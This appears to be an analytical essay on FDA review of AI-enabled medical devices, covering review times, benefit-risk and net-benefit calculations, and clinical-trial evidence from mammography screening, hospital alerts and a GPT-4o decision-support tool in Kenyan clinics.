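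Requests for more information account for a large part of total review time. In fiscal 2024, applicants held the file for 48% of the total time on the average 510(k) and 51% on the average De Novo request. At least a fifth of 510(k)s involved no waiting for the applicant, and the quickest fifth took 58 total days or fewer. A long hold may result from a careless application or from a request for data that the company could not have foreseen, and the figures do not distinguish the two. The FDA's letters to applicants would help, but the agency does not routinely publish them.

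BCG's article, citing industry executives and FDA sources, attributes the delay to a learning curve and a shortage of FDA staff who can review software. Its data only partly support this explanation. Companies can have some 510(k)s reviewed first by an accredited outside organisation, which then sends the FDA a recommendation. The median review time for conventional devices was 114 days without outside review and 29 days with it, while for AI devices it was 134 days without and 115 with. If the FDA simply had too few people, outside review should have helped AI applicants more. It seems more likely that people who can judge this software are scarce everywhere, although the conventional devices that go to outside reviewers may also be unusually simple.

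Staff departures in 2025 provided a rough test of this explanation. In February, the Trump administration dismissed several hundred recently hired FDA staff, including some who worked on AI devices, and then recalled many of the device reviewers. In March, the health department announced about 3,500 further job cuts at the FDA, which it said would spare reviewers. A serious loss of capacity should have lengthened reviews, but review times changed little. For 510(k)s received in fiscal 2025, the average across all devices was 141 total days, two fewer than the year before. In the radiology office, which handles most AI products, the average rose from 142 to 150 days.

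About three of the roughly eight extra days were FDA days, and five were time with applicants. The radiology office also averaged slightly more rounds of review per application, 1.82 against 1.76. Overstretched reviewers could meet their deadlines by sending more questions, and the resulting delay would count as applicant time. The office also accepted 9% more applications that year, so the departures may not have contributed to the delay. In the first half of 2026, the average 510(k) clearance took about 156 days, about a week longer than in 2025, according to MedTech Dive (2026). Average premarket approval time rose from about 402 days to 599, but only 23 devices gained approval, and a few outliers drove the increase.

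Until Congress changed the law in 2012, a company with a new kind of low-risk device had to apply for 510(k) clearance and fail before it could ask for De Novo classification. *Beyond the 510(k)* found that all De Novo classifications before 2013 followed a failed 510(k), while 97% of those from 2017 to August 2023 did not. Average total time for De Novo requests fell from 651 days in fiscal 2009 to 186 in fiscal 2013. The new law doesn't explain most of this drop, because the average had already fallen to 250 days for requests received in fiscal 2012.

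The FDA's current legal powers affect how often a company must apply more than how long each application takes. The agency authorises products and cannot license a trusted company to release any product it chooses, an idea it explored in its Pre-Cert pilot. For software with frequent new versions, several quick reviews can cause more total delay than a single slow review.

### Slow at which stage, and compared with what

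Reported certification times for medical devices in the European Union are longer than typical FDA review times, although critics of the FDA often claim that patients elsewhere get new devices sooner. Private organisations called notified bodies certify most medical devices in the EU under the Medical Device Regulation, which took full effect in May 2021. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, reported in 2022 that certification took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as under the older rules. A typical 510(k) for an AI device takes about five months, and the 2024 median for a De Novo request was 372 days, slightly less than the European average.

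The European figure covers all kinds of devices, comes from an industry that wanted the rules changed, and dates from a time when notified bodies were overloaded with products moving to the new system. European certification also includes an audit of the company's quality system. The figures therefore cannot be compared exactly, but the gap is so wide that the FDA does not appear slower than Europe on certification time alone. A product can still reach Europeans first if its maker needs less evidence to apply there or applies there earlier.

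The AI100 panel's complaint that review is slow was not much stronger when the panel made it than it is now. De Novo requests received in fiscal 2016 took an average of 219 total days, fewer than in any year from 2020 to 2025. The panel may have meant the years that companies such as IDx were then spending in discussions with the agency, which official review times do not include. The complaint is plausible for discussions about a new kind of diagnostic software, though the evidence is mostly one company's history.

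The rest of the delay affects makers of familiar products who want to improve them. Five months is a long wait for a new version of software that reads the same kind of image as the last version, though it is modest for a scanner that a hospital will keep for ten years. The two later IDx-DR reviews took six and nine months.

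## How to weigh benefit against risk when both are uncertain

Whether a six- or nine-month review is too long depends on how much patients lose by waiting and how much harm the review prevents. The FDA rarely knows either amount when it decides. The AI100 panel treated poor understanding of costs and benefits as one cause of slow approval. But uncertainty can also be a good reason to wait, and fairly simple arithmetic shows when it is.

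### The FDA's standard and the factors it considers

For premarket approval and De Novo classification, the law requires "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a device is safe if its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if it will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population. The evidence can come from randomised trials, weaker studies, well-documented case histories or experience with a device already on sale. Isolated case reports and unsupported opinions do not count as proof, though the FDA can treat them as reasons to doubt that a device is safe or effective.

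The law requires reasonable, not absolute, assurance, as FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019) points out. The agency can therefore approve a device while some doubt remains, and has to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) lists what reviewers consider. They look at the type and size of the benefits, how likely a patient is to benefit and how long the effect lasts, as well as how severe, likely and long-lasting any harm is. Diagnostic devices can also harm patients through wrong results. A false positive may lead to unnecessary treatment, and a false negative may keep a patient from getting a treatment that would have worked.

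Reviewers then ask how good the studies were and whether the results apply to the people who will use the device. They also consider how serious the disease is, how much risk patients would accept, what alternatives exist, and whether warnings or training could reduce the risk. The FDA may tolerate more uncertainty when a new technology addresses an unmet need or when studies after release could settle the remaining questions. The guidance on uncertainty adds the probable benefits of earlier access to these factors, so the harm from delay is formally part of the decision.

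One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an implant for people with a severe chronic condition who have tried every other treatment. About 75% of patients would benefit substantially, 1% would die during surgery, and fewer than 3% would have other harmful events. Nobody knows how long the benefit lasts, because the trial followed patients for only a year. The FDA would probably approve the implant, since these patients have few alternatives and most are willing to take the risk.

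That seems a sensible decision, but the guidance does not specify how many patients must benefit to justify one death. It gives reviewers a worksheet but no numerical weights, so two reviewers could agree on all the facts and still reach opposite conclusions.

### Why most AI devices avoid this weighing

Nearly all AI-enabled devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, where the FDA judges benefits and risks by comparison with those of the predicate. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) calls this framework "fundamentally different" from the one for premarket approval and De Novo requests. The FDA does not recommend a benefit-risk assessment for most 510(k)s, and applicants do not typically include clinical data. When the new device's technology differs from the predicate's, the approach depends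 on how the two compare:

| New device compared with its predicate | Lower or equal risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Higher or equal benefit | Generally equivalent, with no benefit-risk assessment | FDA recommends an assessment |
| Lower benefit | FDA recommends an assessment | Generally not equivalent |

In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded that 510(k) clearance was "not intended to evaluate the safety and effectiveness" of devices. According to Policy & Medicine's *Institute of Medicine Report Medical Devices and the Public’s Health* (2011), the committee thought clearance could not become such an evaluation as long as applicants had only to show equivalence to a previously cleared device.

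The first decision in a chain of clearances therefore matters a great deal. If the FDA had overestimated the benefit of the stroke-alert software it authorised in 2018, the dozens of clearances that followed might not have exposed the mistake. The agency says one reason to consider De Novo requests carefully is that later devices may be compared with the one it authorises.

This weakens the AI100 panel's explanation for delay. Doubt about whether a tool helps patients is unlikely to delay many 510(k)s, because the FDA can usually clear a device without settling that question. The explanation is more plausible for De Novo requests and premarket approvals, and for the discussions beforehand about what evidence to collect.

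### Net benefit

Comparing a device with its predicate can still involve a difficult trade-off. A new version of a diagnostic tool might miss more sick patients than the old one but raise fewer false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many false alarms one correct detection is worth.

The usual statistics for judging a model do not show whether its benefits outweigh its risks. *Decision curve analysis* describes a comparison of two models for predicting prostate cancer. One was better at ranking men by risk, but its predicted risks did not match the observed rates as well as they should have. A doctor could not tell from those two facts which model to use.

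Vickers and Elkin proposed a solution in 2006, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains. They calculated a tool's net benefit, which counts its true positives per patient and subtracts its false positives, weighted by how much harm they do:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, and n the number of patients. The threshold, p, is the lowest risk of disease at which a clinician would act, for example by ordering a biopsy.

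*Decision curve analysis revisited* shows that the weight p/(1 − p) follows from the clinician's choice of p, the risk of disease above which they would treat. Treatment is worthwhile if the chance of disease times the gain from treating a sick patient exceeds the chance of no disease times the loss from treating a healthy one. When the risk is exactly p, the two products are equal, so the loss divided by the gain equals p/(1 − p). A clinician who sets p at 10% is willing to treat nine healthy people to reach one sick person, so for that clinician a false positive does one-ninth as much harm as a true positive does good.

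Suppose a hospital uses a tool on 10,000 patients, of whom 5% are ill. The tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

- There are 500 sick patients, and the tool flags 80% of them, which makes 400 true positives.
- There are 9,500 healthy patients, and the tool wrongly flags 10% of them, which makes 950 false positives.
- At a threshold of 10%, the weight is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111.
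- Net benefit is 400/10,000 − (950/10,000) × 0.111, which is 0.040 − 0.011, or about 0.029.

A net benefit of 0.029 is equivalent to finding about 290 of the sick patients with no false alarms. Treating everyone would produce 500 true positives and 9,500 false positives, for a net benefit of about −0.056. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, so the tool is better than either alternative.

Net benefit falls as the threshold rises and reaches zero at about 30%, which is the share of flagged patients who are really ill (400 out of 1,350). A clinician who wants at least a 30% chance of disease before acting gains nothing from the flag, because a flagged patient's chance is just under 30%. A clinician who would act at a risk below about 1.2% does better by treating everyone than by following the flag.

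The result is sensitive to the tool's accuracy and to who the patients are:

| Case | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at p = 10% | Threshold at which net benefit is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% ill, sensitivity 80% | 400 | 950 | 0.029 | 30% |
| 5% ill, sensitivity 60% | 300 | 950 | 0.019 | 24% |
| 1% ill, sensitivity 80% | 80 | 990 | −0.003 | 7% |

The tool is as accurate in the last case as in the first, but there it does more harm than good at a 10% threshold because so few of the patients are ill. A tool that works well in a specialist clinic can therefore be worse than no tool when used to screen the general public.

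The same method can compare a device with its predicate. Suppose the tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is the predicate, and a new version has 75% sensitivity and 93% specificity. Among the 10,000 patients, 5% of whom are ill, the new version finds 25 fewer sick people and raises 285 fewer false alarms. It is better for a clinician who acts at a 10% risk and worse for one who acts at 5%. The two versions are equally good at a threshold of about 8%. Whether the new version is "as safe and effective" as the predicate therefore depends on the threshold chosen.

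The choice of threshold is subjective, and it varies between clinicians and between patients. According to *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning during breast irradiation*, in most applications nobody can measure the gains and losses on which the threshold depends. Analysts therefore usually calculate net benefit across the range of thresholds that reasonable people might choose. If one tool has the higher net benefit throughout that range, people can agree on the tool without agreeing on a threshold. The calculation also assumes that finding the disease helps the patient, which only evidence on patients' health can confirm.

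### The two regulatory errors

A regulator can approve a harmful product or delay a good one. Either mistake can kill people, but the victims of a bad approval are usually easier to identify. Newspapers can name patients who died after using an approved drug. Patients who died because a drug was not yet available are hard to tell apart from others who died of the disease, and FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) describes them as buried in an "invisible graveyard". FEE and the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argue that fear of blame makes the FDA too cautious.

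This incentive exists, but it does not show that the FDA is too cautious overall, because companies and patients also press it to approve products. People harmed by delay can become visible if they organise. In 1988, HIV activists protested outside the FDA, chanting "how many people have you killed today?" The agency responded by introducing accelerated approval, which lets companies sell some drugs on preliminary evidence while they complete further trials (Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, 2025, *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*).

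The difference in visibility may also be smaller for diagnostic software than for drugs. An unusual side effect can be traced to a drug fairly easily, whereas a tumour that software missed looks much like one a doctor missed. If nobody notices the harm, the regulator has less blame to fear from approving a bad product.

### Three policies for an invented tool

An invented example helps to compare the harm from the two errors. Suppose a new diagnostic tool will be useful for the next five years, until something better replaces it. There is a 70% chance that it saves 100 lives a year and a 30% chance that it causes 150 deaths a year, perhaps because doctors trust it when it misses a disease they would have caught themselves.

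One policy is to approve the tool at once and leave it on sale. The expected number of lives saved is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25 a year, or 125 over five years.

Alternatively, the regulator could require a one-year trial before approval. Assume the trial always correctly shows whether the tool works. If the tool works, it saves 400 lives over the remaining four years. If it is harmful, it never goes on sale. Requiring the trial therefore saves an expected 0.7 × 400 = 280 lives, 155 more than approving the tool without a trial and leaving it on sale.

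The regulator could also approve the tool at once and withdraw it after m years if it turns out to be harmful. A tool that works saves 500 lives over the full five years, and a harmful one causes 150 deaths a year until it is withdrawn. The expected net number of lives saved is 0.7 × 500 − 0.3 × 150 × m, or 350 − 45m.

This policy saves 305 lives if withdrawal takes one year, which is more than the 280 saved by the trial, but only 260 if withdrawal takes two years. The two policies are equal when 350 − 45m = 280, where m is the number of years withdrawal takes, which gives m = 70/45, or about 1.6 years. The 70 is the expected number of lives lost by keeping a possibly good tool off the market for a year, and the 45 is the expected number lost for each year that a possibly harmful tool stays on sale.

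Changing the assumptions can reverse the ranking:

| Assumption | Approve and never withdraw | Trial first | Slowest withdrawal that still matches the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 125 | 280 | 1.6 years |
| 50% chance that the tool works | −125 | 200 | 0.7 years |
| 90% chance that the tool works | 375 | 360 | Approval wins even without withdrawal |
| A harmful tool costs 300 lives a year | −100 | 280 | 0.8 years |
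| The trial takes two years | 125 | 210 | 3.1 years |

Real trials also give wrong results. Suppose the one-year trial rejects one in ten good tools and passes one in twenty harmful ones, and the regulator never withdraws a tool that passes. The trial's expected total then falls from 280 to 243, and early approval with withdrawal is better if withdrawal takes less than about 2.4 years.

Another assumption is that a year of delay is a year of use lost for good. This is reasonable for software that a competitor will soon overtake. If the tool would still have its full five useful years after a one-year delay, the loss would be smaller and the case for a trial stronger.

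In principle, the company could run the same trial after approval. If the trial still took a year and the regulator acted on the result immediately, m would be one, and early approval would save 25 more lives than running the trial first. But the FDA reports that patients are hard to recruit for studies of approved devices, because they can get the device without joining. Recruitment may be less of a problem for hospital software, since a hospital can switch a tool on in some wards and not others.

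### How strong the evidence should be

A regulator that requires a trial must also decide how convincing the result has to be. For drugs, the usual threshold is 2.5%, which means that a trial of a drug that does nothing should have no more than a 2.5% chance of producing a result good enough for approval. For trials of the same size, a stricter threshold lets through fewer useless drugs but rejects more drugs that work.

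In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked for the threshold that would minimize expected harm for each disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo explain the calculation in their 2015 working paper. They first estimated how bad each error would be for one patient, on a scale where death counts as 1. For rejecting an effective drug, they used the severity of the disease, calculated from deaths and disability in the United States in 2010. For approving an ineffective one, they used 0.07 for every disease, an estimate of the harm from adverse effects of medical treatment.

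They then assumed a 50% chance that the drug works. They also counted the harm from the trial itself, in which some patients may take a useless drug while everyone else waits for a drug that may work. Finally, they calculated the combination of threshold and trial size that minimised the expected harm.

| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
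| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, rejecting an effective drug does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one, so the model's best threshold allows a 28% chance of approving a useless drug. For prostate cancer, approving a useless drug is the worse error, and the best threshold is stricter than the usual 2.5%. On these figures, the FDA is too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others.

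This reasoning does not transfer directly to diagnostic software. In the model, a bad drug does the same modest harm whatever disease it is for. A bad diagnostic tool may cause doctors to miss the disease, so the harm from approving it also grows with the disease's severity. The fact that a disease is deadly is therefore a weaker reason for lenient approval of diagnostic software than of drugs.

### Objections to these calculations

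The most obvious objection is that someone has to make up the probabilities. Raising the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% raises the best threshold from 27.9% to 51.2%, partly because the optimal trial in the model also becomes smaller. At that threshold, a useless drug would be slightly more likely to pass than to fail.

Models can also disagree too widely for a regulator to simply adopt the threshold from any one of them. For breast cancer, the 2015 paper gives a best threshold of 1.35%. A 2017 paper by Montazerhodjat, Lo and two other colleagues recommended 17.6%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *A Tool to Make FDA Drug Approval Practices Transparent*. Bravo, Corcoran and Long, whose model later appeared in *Flexible Drug Approval Policies*, recommended 4.6%. They attributed the gap from 17.6% to effects over time that their model includes, such as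 how long an effective drug takes to replace an ineffective one.

The probabilities may also depend on the threshold. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) assumes that a large drug trial costs $200 million. If a useless drug had a 2.5% chance of passing, a company that tested it would lose money on average unless approval was worth more than $8 billion. With a 27.9% chance, approval would need to be worth only about $720 million. A looser threshold would therefore encourage companies to test more drugs that they expected to fail, and the assumed 50% chance of success would become too optimistic. The paper suggests that the FDA might loosen the threshold for less lucrative drugs, for which this incentive is weaker.

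However, a regulator that doesn't state a probability still makes an assumption about it when choosing a policy. In the three-policy example, approving the tool without any plan to withdraw it beats the trial only if the chance that it works is above about 88%. A regulator that chose this policy to save lives would be assuming that the chance is at least that high. The calculation is useful even without a precise estimate, because reviewers may be able to agree that the chance is well below 88%.

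Expected totals also don't show who bears the harm. Suppose one-tenth of the 10,000 patients in the net benefit example belong to a minority group, with the same rates of illness and false alarms as everyone else. The tool could find 84% of the sick patients in the majority and 44% of those in the minority, and its overall sensitivity would still be 80%. Net benefit would fall to zero at a threshold of about 31% for the majority but 19% for the minority. If a clinician acts at a 25% risk, the tool would therefore benefit the majority and harm the minority. The FDA can limit a device to the groups that benefit, but only if the study was large enough to identify them.

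The people killed by a harmful tool are also different from those a good one would have saved. Someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one could count each death from the tool twice. This has the same effect as raising the harm to 300 lives a year, and it cuts the longest acceptable time to withdrawal from 1.6 years to 0.8.

Early approval also depends on being able to remove a bad product. The implant in the FDA's example would stay in the patient's body even after a doctor turned it off, and could still break or cause a reaction. Software is easier to turn off, but someone must first detect the harm, and the company or the regulator must then act. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that drug companies may delay reporting bad news to postpone a withdrawal. They also report that, of 46 cancer uses that moved from conditional to final approval, 9 lacked statistically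 significant evidence of benefit in the medical literature.

The FDA can require studies after release as a condition of premarket approval, and can withdraw the approval if the company does not carry them out. But very few AI-enabled devices have gone through premarket approval. And withdrawing one tool might not be enough if other companies have already used it as a predicate for similar products.

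Regulators may never discover some harms. If the regulator withdrew four out of five harmful tools after a year but never discovered the fifth, early approval in the original example would save an expected 269 lives, compared with 280 for the trial.

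## What trials show about benefit and harm to patients

The last example used invented figures for a tool that either saved 100 lives or caused 150 deaths a year. Regulators rarely have such figures for real software, because few companies run trials that follow patients long enough to see whether they live longer or stay healthier.

### Counting the trials of authorised devices

Abulibdeh and colleagues tried to find every such trial for the 1,357 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They used a program to search the agency's 510(k) summaries for links to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register of trials, and then checked the links by hand. They also ran an automated search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device and manufacturer names combined with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission".

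| Evidence linked to the device | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the register | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed paper | 12 | 0.9% |
| A trial whose main measure was a patient-centred outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes here include survival, serious illness, function and quality of life. Of the 34 trials, 28 instead used a surrogate endpoint, a measure that takes the place of such an outcome. The most common surrogate was diagnostic accuracy. Three other trials measured processes such as workflow efficiency. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 25 had 500 or fewer participants. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three trials.

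The search method probably missed some trials. An FDA summary describes the evidence a company had when it applied, so it cannot link to a trial registered later. One likely omission is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which tested the program Transpara in Sweden. MASAI is on ClinicalTrials.gov, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as FDA-approved. But the census lists no single-country trial from outside the United States, although it gives one trial's location as unknown. The PubMed search could easily have missed MASAI too, because the abstract of its main paper does not name the software. Abulibdeh and colleagues do cite an earlier MASAI paper in their introduction.

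The 34 studies also vary in design. The paper's abstract describes them as prospective, meaning that researchers collect new data as the study goes along, but its table lists four as retrospective. The paper also describes 62% of the studies as observational, so at most about 13 can have been trials that assigned patients to care with or without the device.

Even so, the main finding is hard to overturn. If the census had missed nine out of every ten outcome trials, the true number would be 30, or about 2% of devices. The census has no comparison group, so it cannot show that AI devices have weaker evidence than other devices. It also counts scanners and image-sharpening software, for which few people would expect a trial that measures survival.

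### Mammography screening

MASAI is the largest randomised trial in this field. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to Sweden's standard reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, two read those that scored 10, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

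The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening is due or within two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, gives the detection rates from an earlier analysis.

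| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether the rate of interval cancers with AI would be at most 20% higher than the standard rate. This 20% was its non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance the trial was designed to tolerate. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just inside the margin, so the trial met its goal. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes both a large reduction and a modest increase. Radiologists did 44% less reading with AI.

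At these rates, screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers than standard screening, but interval cancers fell by only 11, from 93 to 82 according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have harmed the woman, and treating them would not help her. Such overdiagnosis would also raise the sensitivity figure, since every extra cancer counts as one that screening found. Sánchez points out that none of MASAI's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

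The savings in labour may not carry over to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. There the software would have to replace that radiologist or help them find more cancers, and MASAI did not test either use.

### Alerts about hospital patients

Software that warns of serious illness in hospital has more direct evidence on survival, because deaths there are common enough for trials to compare death rates within months. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial in Taiwan of 15,965 patients treated by 39 doctors. The software estimated each patient's risk of death from their ECG. In the alert group, doctors received its report and a warning about high-risk patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death per 140 patients.

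The estimated reduction in the death rate was 17% (confidence interval 1% to 30%). The benefit was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, who also received more intensive care, as one would expect if the alerts worked. In a secondary result for that high-risk group, 0.2% of alert patients died of heart disease compared with 2.4% of controls. This 93% reduction looks too good and is probably due in part to small numbers. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that several of the researchers declared a financial interest in the system. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome, though it did not cover every kind of hospital alert.

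Nurses check on a patient more often and write more notes when something seems wrong. CONCERN, an American early-warning system, turns those patterns into a green, yellow or red icon in the patient's record. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) covered 60,893 hospital stays in 74 units of four hospitals. Half of the units displayed the icon. NEJM Clinician gives the death rates as 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower with the icon.

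That is a remarkable effect for a coloured icon that came with no new rules for responding to it, and it may be inflated because the analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event. If a patient moved unexpectedly to intensive care and later died, the analysis counted the transfer and not the death. Unplanned transfers were 25% more likely in the units with the icon, so the analysis could have missed more deaths there. Earlier transfer may equally be how the system saved lives. Comparing all deaths, including those that followed a transfer or other serious event, would help to separate the two explanations. The researchers also had to correct their result for length of stay. The preprint put the adjusted reduction at about 9%, while *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected figure as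 4%.

Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials of systems that watch for deterioration outside intensive care. They could combine only six of them, with 13,716 observations, to estimate the effect on deaths. CONCERN was not among the six because it included intensive care units. For systems based on predictive models, the odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, with a plausible range of 0.61 to 2.31, which is compatible with either a large benefit or serious harm. They rated their confidence in all these comparisons as very low.

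Disappointing results in this field go back at least to the 2010s. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, a hospital sent alerts from a validated algorithm straight to its rapid response team. The trial included 571 patients, and 17.8% of the alert group went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of the others.

The clearest warning about harm comes from a trial of an alert that used a simple rule, not machine learning. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson and colleagues, BMJ, 2021) reports the trial, which randomised 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. When blood tests showed that a patient's kidneys were suddenly failing, the doctor received a pop-up with a set of relevant orders. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% under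 usual care. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% under usual care.

Only 765 patients were at those two hospitals, and a difference in one subgroup can arise by chance. Nobody has established why the alert would increase deaths. Doctors might have stopped useful drugs or given too much fluid, and smaller hospitals may have had fewer kidney specialists to advise them. The finding makes it hard to assume that a correct and apparently harmless message can do no damage, though it doesn't prove that kidney alerts cause deaths.

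The Epic Sepsis Model failed at an earlier point, because it often did not identify the right patients. In an outside evaluation that Wong and colleagues published in 2021, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients, as Abulibdeh and colleagues recount. Sánchez gives its area under the curve as 0.63, which means it would score a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The evaluation measured accuracy and did not count deaths, so it does not show how many patients the model harmed or helped. Because the FDA had not reviewed the model, its failure is a stronger argument against leaving such software unreviewed than against the agency's standards.

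STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. A more recent study examined a different Epic product, the Deterioration Index, which sent data to rapid response teams every 15 minutes. The death rate among high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the product was introduced, according to NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*. That is a 24% fall in the odds of death, or 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the adjustment may not have removed every difference between the earlier and later patients, and hospitals often change other things when they install a new system.

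### Language-model assistants in Kenyan clinics

Some of the best evidence on language models in everyday care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to check the clinical officer's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but does not have to follow it.

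*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. But the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so reviewers may have rated some care as better mainly because the notes were better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

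A randomised trial followed in April 2025, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering a missed diagnosis or other safety event. Six family doctors judged the cases without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

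Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. Agweyu and colleagues concluded that the effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had designed the trial to detect a 50% reduction in the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

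In a review of 2,000 visits, notes from the AI group were more likely to contain an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The researchers found no clear improvement in antibiotic prescribing or the treatment of high blood pressure. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalized, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI tool. Rare harms could still have gone undetected. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospitalizations could take more than 100,000 patients.

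Earlier, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024, apparently from Penda's previous version of the tool. Doctors judged that the model had given actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, clinicians fully removed a risk in their first notes. These totals do not show the net effect on health, because the risks may have differed in seriousness.

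Judgements of harm also depend on who makes them. Penda's quality team had audited 100 randomly chosen cases from the tool's first version and found no harmful advice. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful by the team's standard, the chance of finding none in a sample of that size would be less than one in a thousand. The two groups of reviewers probably defined harm differently, or the tool or its use changed between the reviews.

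### From an accurate output to a healthier patient

A prediction affects a patient's health only if it changes what somebody does. For it to help, the software must identify the right patient, the clinician must not already know about the problem, the clinician must act, and the action must work.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 hospital patients are about to deteriorate and the software flags 80% of them, or 40. If staff have already noticed half of those, 20 of the warnings are new to them. If they respond to half of the new warnings, they treat 10 patients earlier. If earlier treatment prevents death in one of every ten, the software saves one life. Raising its sensitivity from 80% to 90% would save about one more life for every 8,000 patients, while persuading staff to respond to every new warning would save one more for every 1,000. This calculation ignores the time staff spend on false alarms,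 which could reduce the benefit or outweigh it.

The trials include failures at most of these steps. The Epic Sepsis Model missed most of the patients it was meant to find. At Penda, doctors rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. Clinicians responded to kidney alerts in some cases, but no specific drug reverses most sudden kidney failure, so an earlier warning is less useful than it would be for a condition with a good treatment.

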